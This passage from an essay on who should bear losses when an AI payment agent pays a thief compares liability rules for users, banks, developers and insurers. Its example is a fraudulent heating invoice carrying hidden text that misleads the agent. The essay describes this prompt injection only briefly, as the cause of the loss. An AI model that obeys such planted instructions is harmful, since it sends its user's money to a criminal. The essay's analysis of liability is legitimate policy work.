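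The objection that the payment company can't see the customer's instructions doesn't apply here, because the record shows them. American Express also often acts for both the cardholder and the shop, so it sees both ends of a purchase. It can prevent errors more cheaply than an ordinary bank because it decides which agents to register and can compare each purchase with the request. The promise therefore fits Calabresi's argument. The promise is also good advertising, and it may not cost much yet, since few people were buying things through agents at the time (Fortune, 2026).

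The guarantee would probably not help with the heating invoice, because the thief asked for a bank transfer. It also would not cover Goodwin's connecting flight with only an hour to clear customs, because that ticket matches everything the traveller wrote down. The other networks have promised fewer new protections. Mastercard says purchases through its agent tool will have the same protections as any other, and Visa's chief executive expects its rules to evolve, Payments Dive reports.

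An insurer pays whether or not any company broke a duty. Individuals can buy cyber cover by itself or add it to some household policies. In the invented example, an insurer would have to charge the woman at least $3.60, her expected loss, plus enough to cover its own expenses. But people who think their risk is high are more likely to buy. If half of the buyers faced a 1 in 10 chance of the same theft, the premium would have to exceed $90, and people with ordinary risks would not buy.

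The wording of a policy can also defeat a claim. Chor describes a woman who lost S$5,000 after she entered her card details and a login code on a fake website. She had scam insurance, but it covered only scams that arrived through listed channels, such as phone calls, emails and WhatsApp, so the insurer refused to pay and the mediation centre's adjudicator dismissed her claim. The heating invoice arrived by email, but an insurer might still argue that the policy covers only scams that deceive the policyholder, not her software.

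A household policy also does little to prevent theft. An insurer could offer a discount to owners who require approval for new payees, but it can't repair the agent. If the developer buys the insurance instead, the insurer can require the approval step for every customer as a condition of coverage.

### Four rules for agents

The table compares four rules for a payment that an agent sends to a thief.

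| Who pays | What the woman recovers | Who has a reason to improve security | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Nothing | The companies, only to protect their reputations | She can't see hidden text or inspect the agent |
| The bank | $1,800, less any excess | The bank | It may block agents or turn risky customers away |
| The developer | $1,800, if the developer can pay | The developer | Small firms and free agents may have no money |
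| Whichever company breached a duty | $1,800 after a breach, otherwise nothing | Both, but only as far as their duties go | Someone must write the duties and prove the breach |

Making the user pay is the hardest rule to defend. It costs little to administer and gives her a strong reason to be careful, but being careful doesn't protect her from text she can't see. The rule makes more sense for losses she could easily have avoided, such as those that result from switching off a clearly explained limit.

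The bank is a good choice when the best clue is in the payment itself, such as a new payee or a suspicious receiving account. It also has money, a complaints department and a regulator. But if the bank pays for everything, it pays for misread orders that it could not have detected, and the developer saves the 30 cents. The bank's cheapest response might be to ban agents, as several American banks have partly done. A ban prevents these thefts, but everyone loses the use of the agent.

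Developer liability suits misread orders and hidden instructions, since only the developer can change how the agent reads an email. It produced the second-lowest total in the example. Its weakness is the fifth premise, because a start-up or a volunteer may be unable to pay for a flaw that affects every user. Compulsory insurance would help when the developer is a company but would do little for volunteers.

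Holding companies liable only for breached duties gave the lowest total, because both companies acted. But a developer that has met its duties pays nothing for the remaining thefts, so it has no financial reason to look for a better check. This matters more for agents than for text messages, because attackers keep finding new ways to deceive agents and a regulator may take years to revise a list of duties. A duty to test against new attacks would stay useful longer than a duty to strip out one kind of invisible character.

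This rule also leaves the woman with the whole $1,800 loss if both companies complied. By assumption, the companies have already taken every precaution worth its cost, so making her bear the loss prevents nothing. The case for spreading the loss is strongest here. Such losses average about 54 cents per customer a year, and the bank or the developer could cover them by charging each customer that amount.

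Legislators could combine the rules. The bank would refund her first, as in Britain, and then claim the money from the developer if the developer had skipped a required precaution. She would not need to work out which company was at fault or obtain the developer's log. The bank could also combine many customers' small losses into one claim worth pursuing. Developers would need to keep records and show them to the bank, leaving out her private letters.

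This arrangement still fails when the bank has no developer to claim from. If a hobbyist connects a free agent written by a volunteer, the bank bears the whole loss. The bank could reasonably limit such agents to reading balances, or to paying from an account that holds a few hundred dollars, and let the hobbyist accept the risk of anything more.
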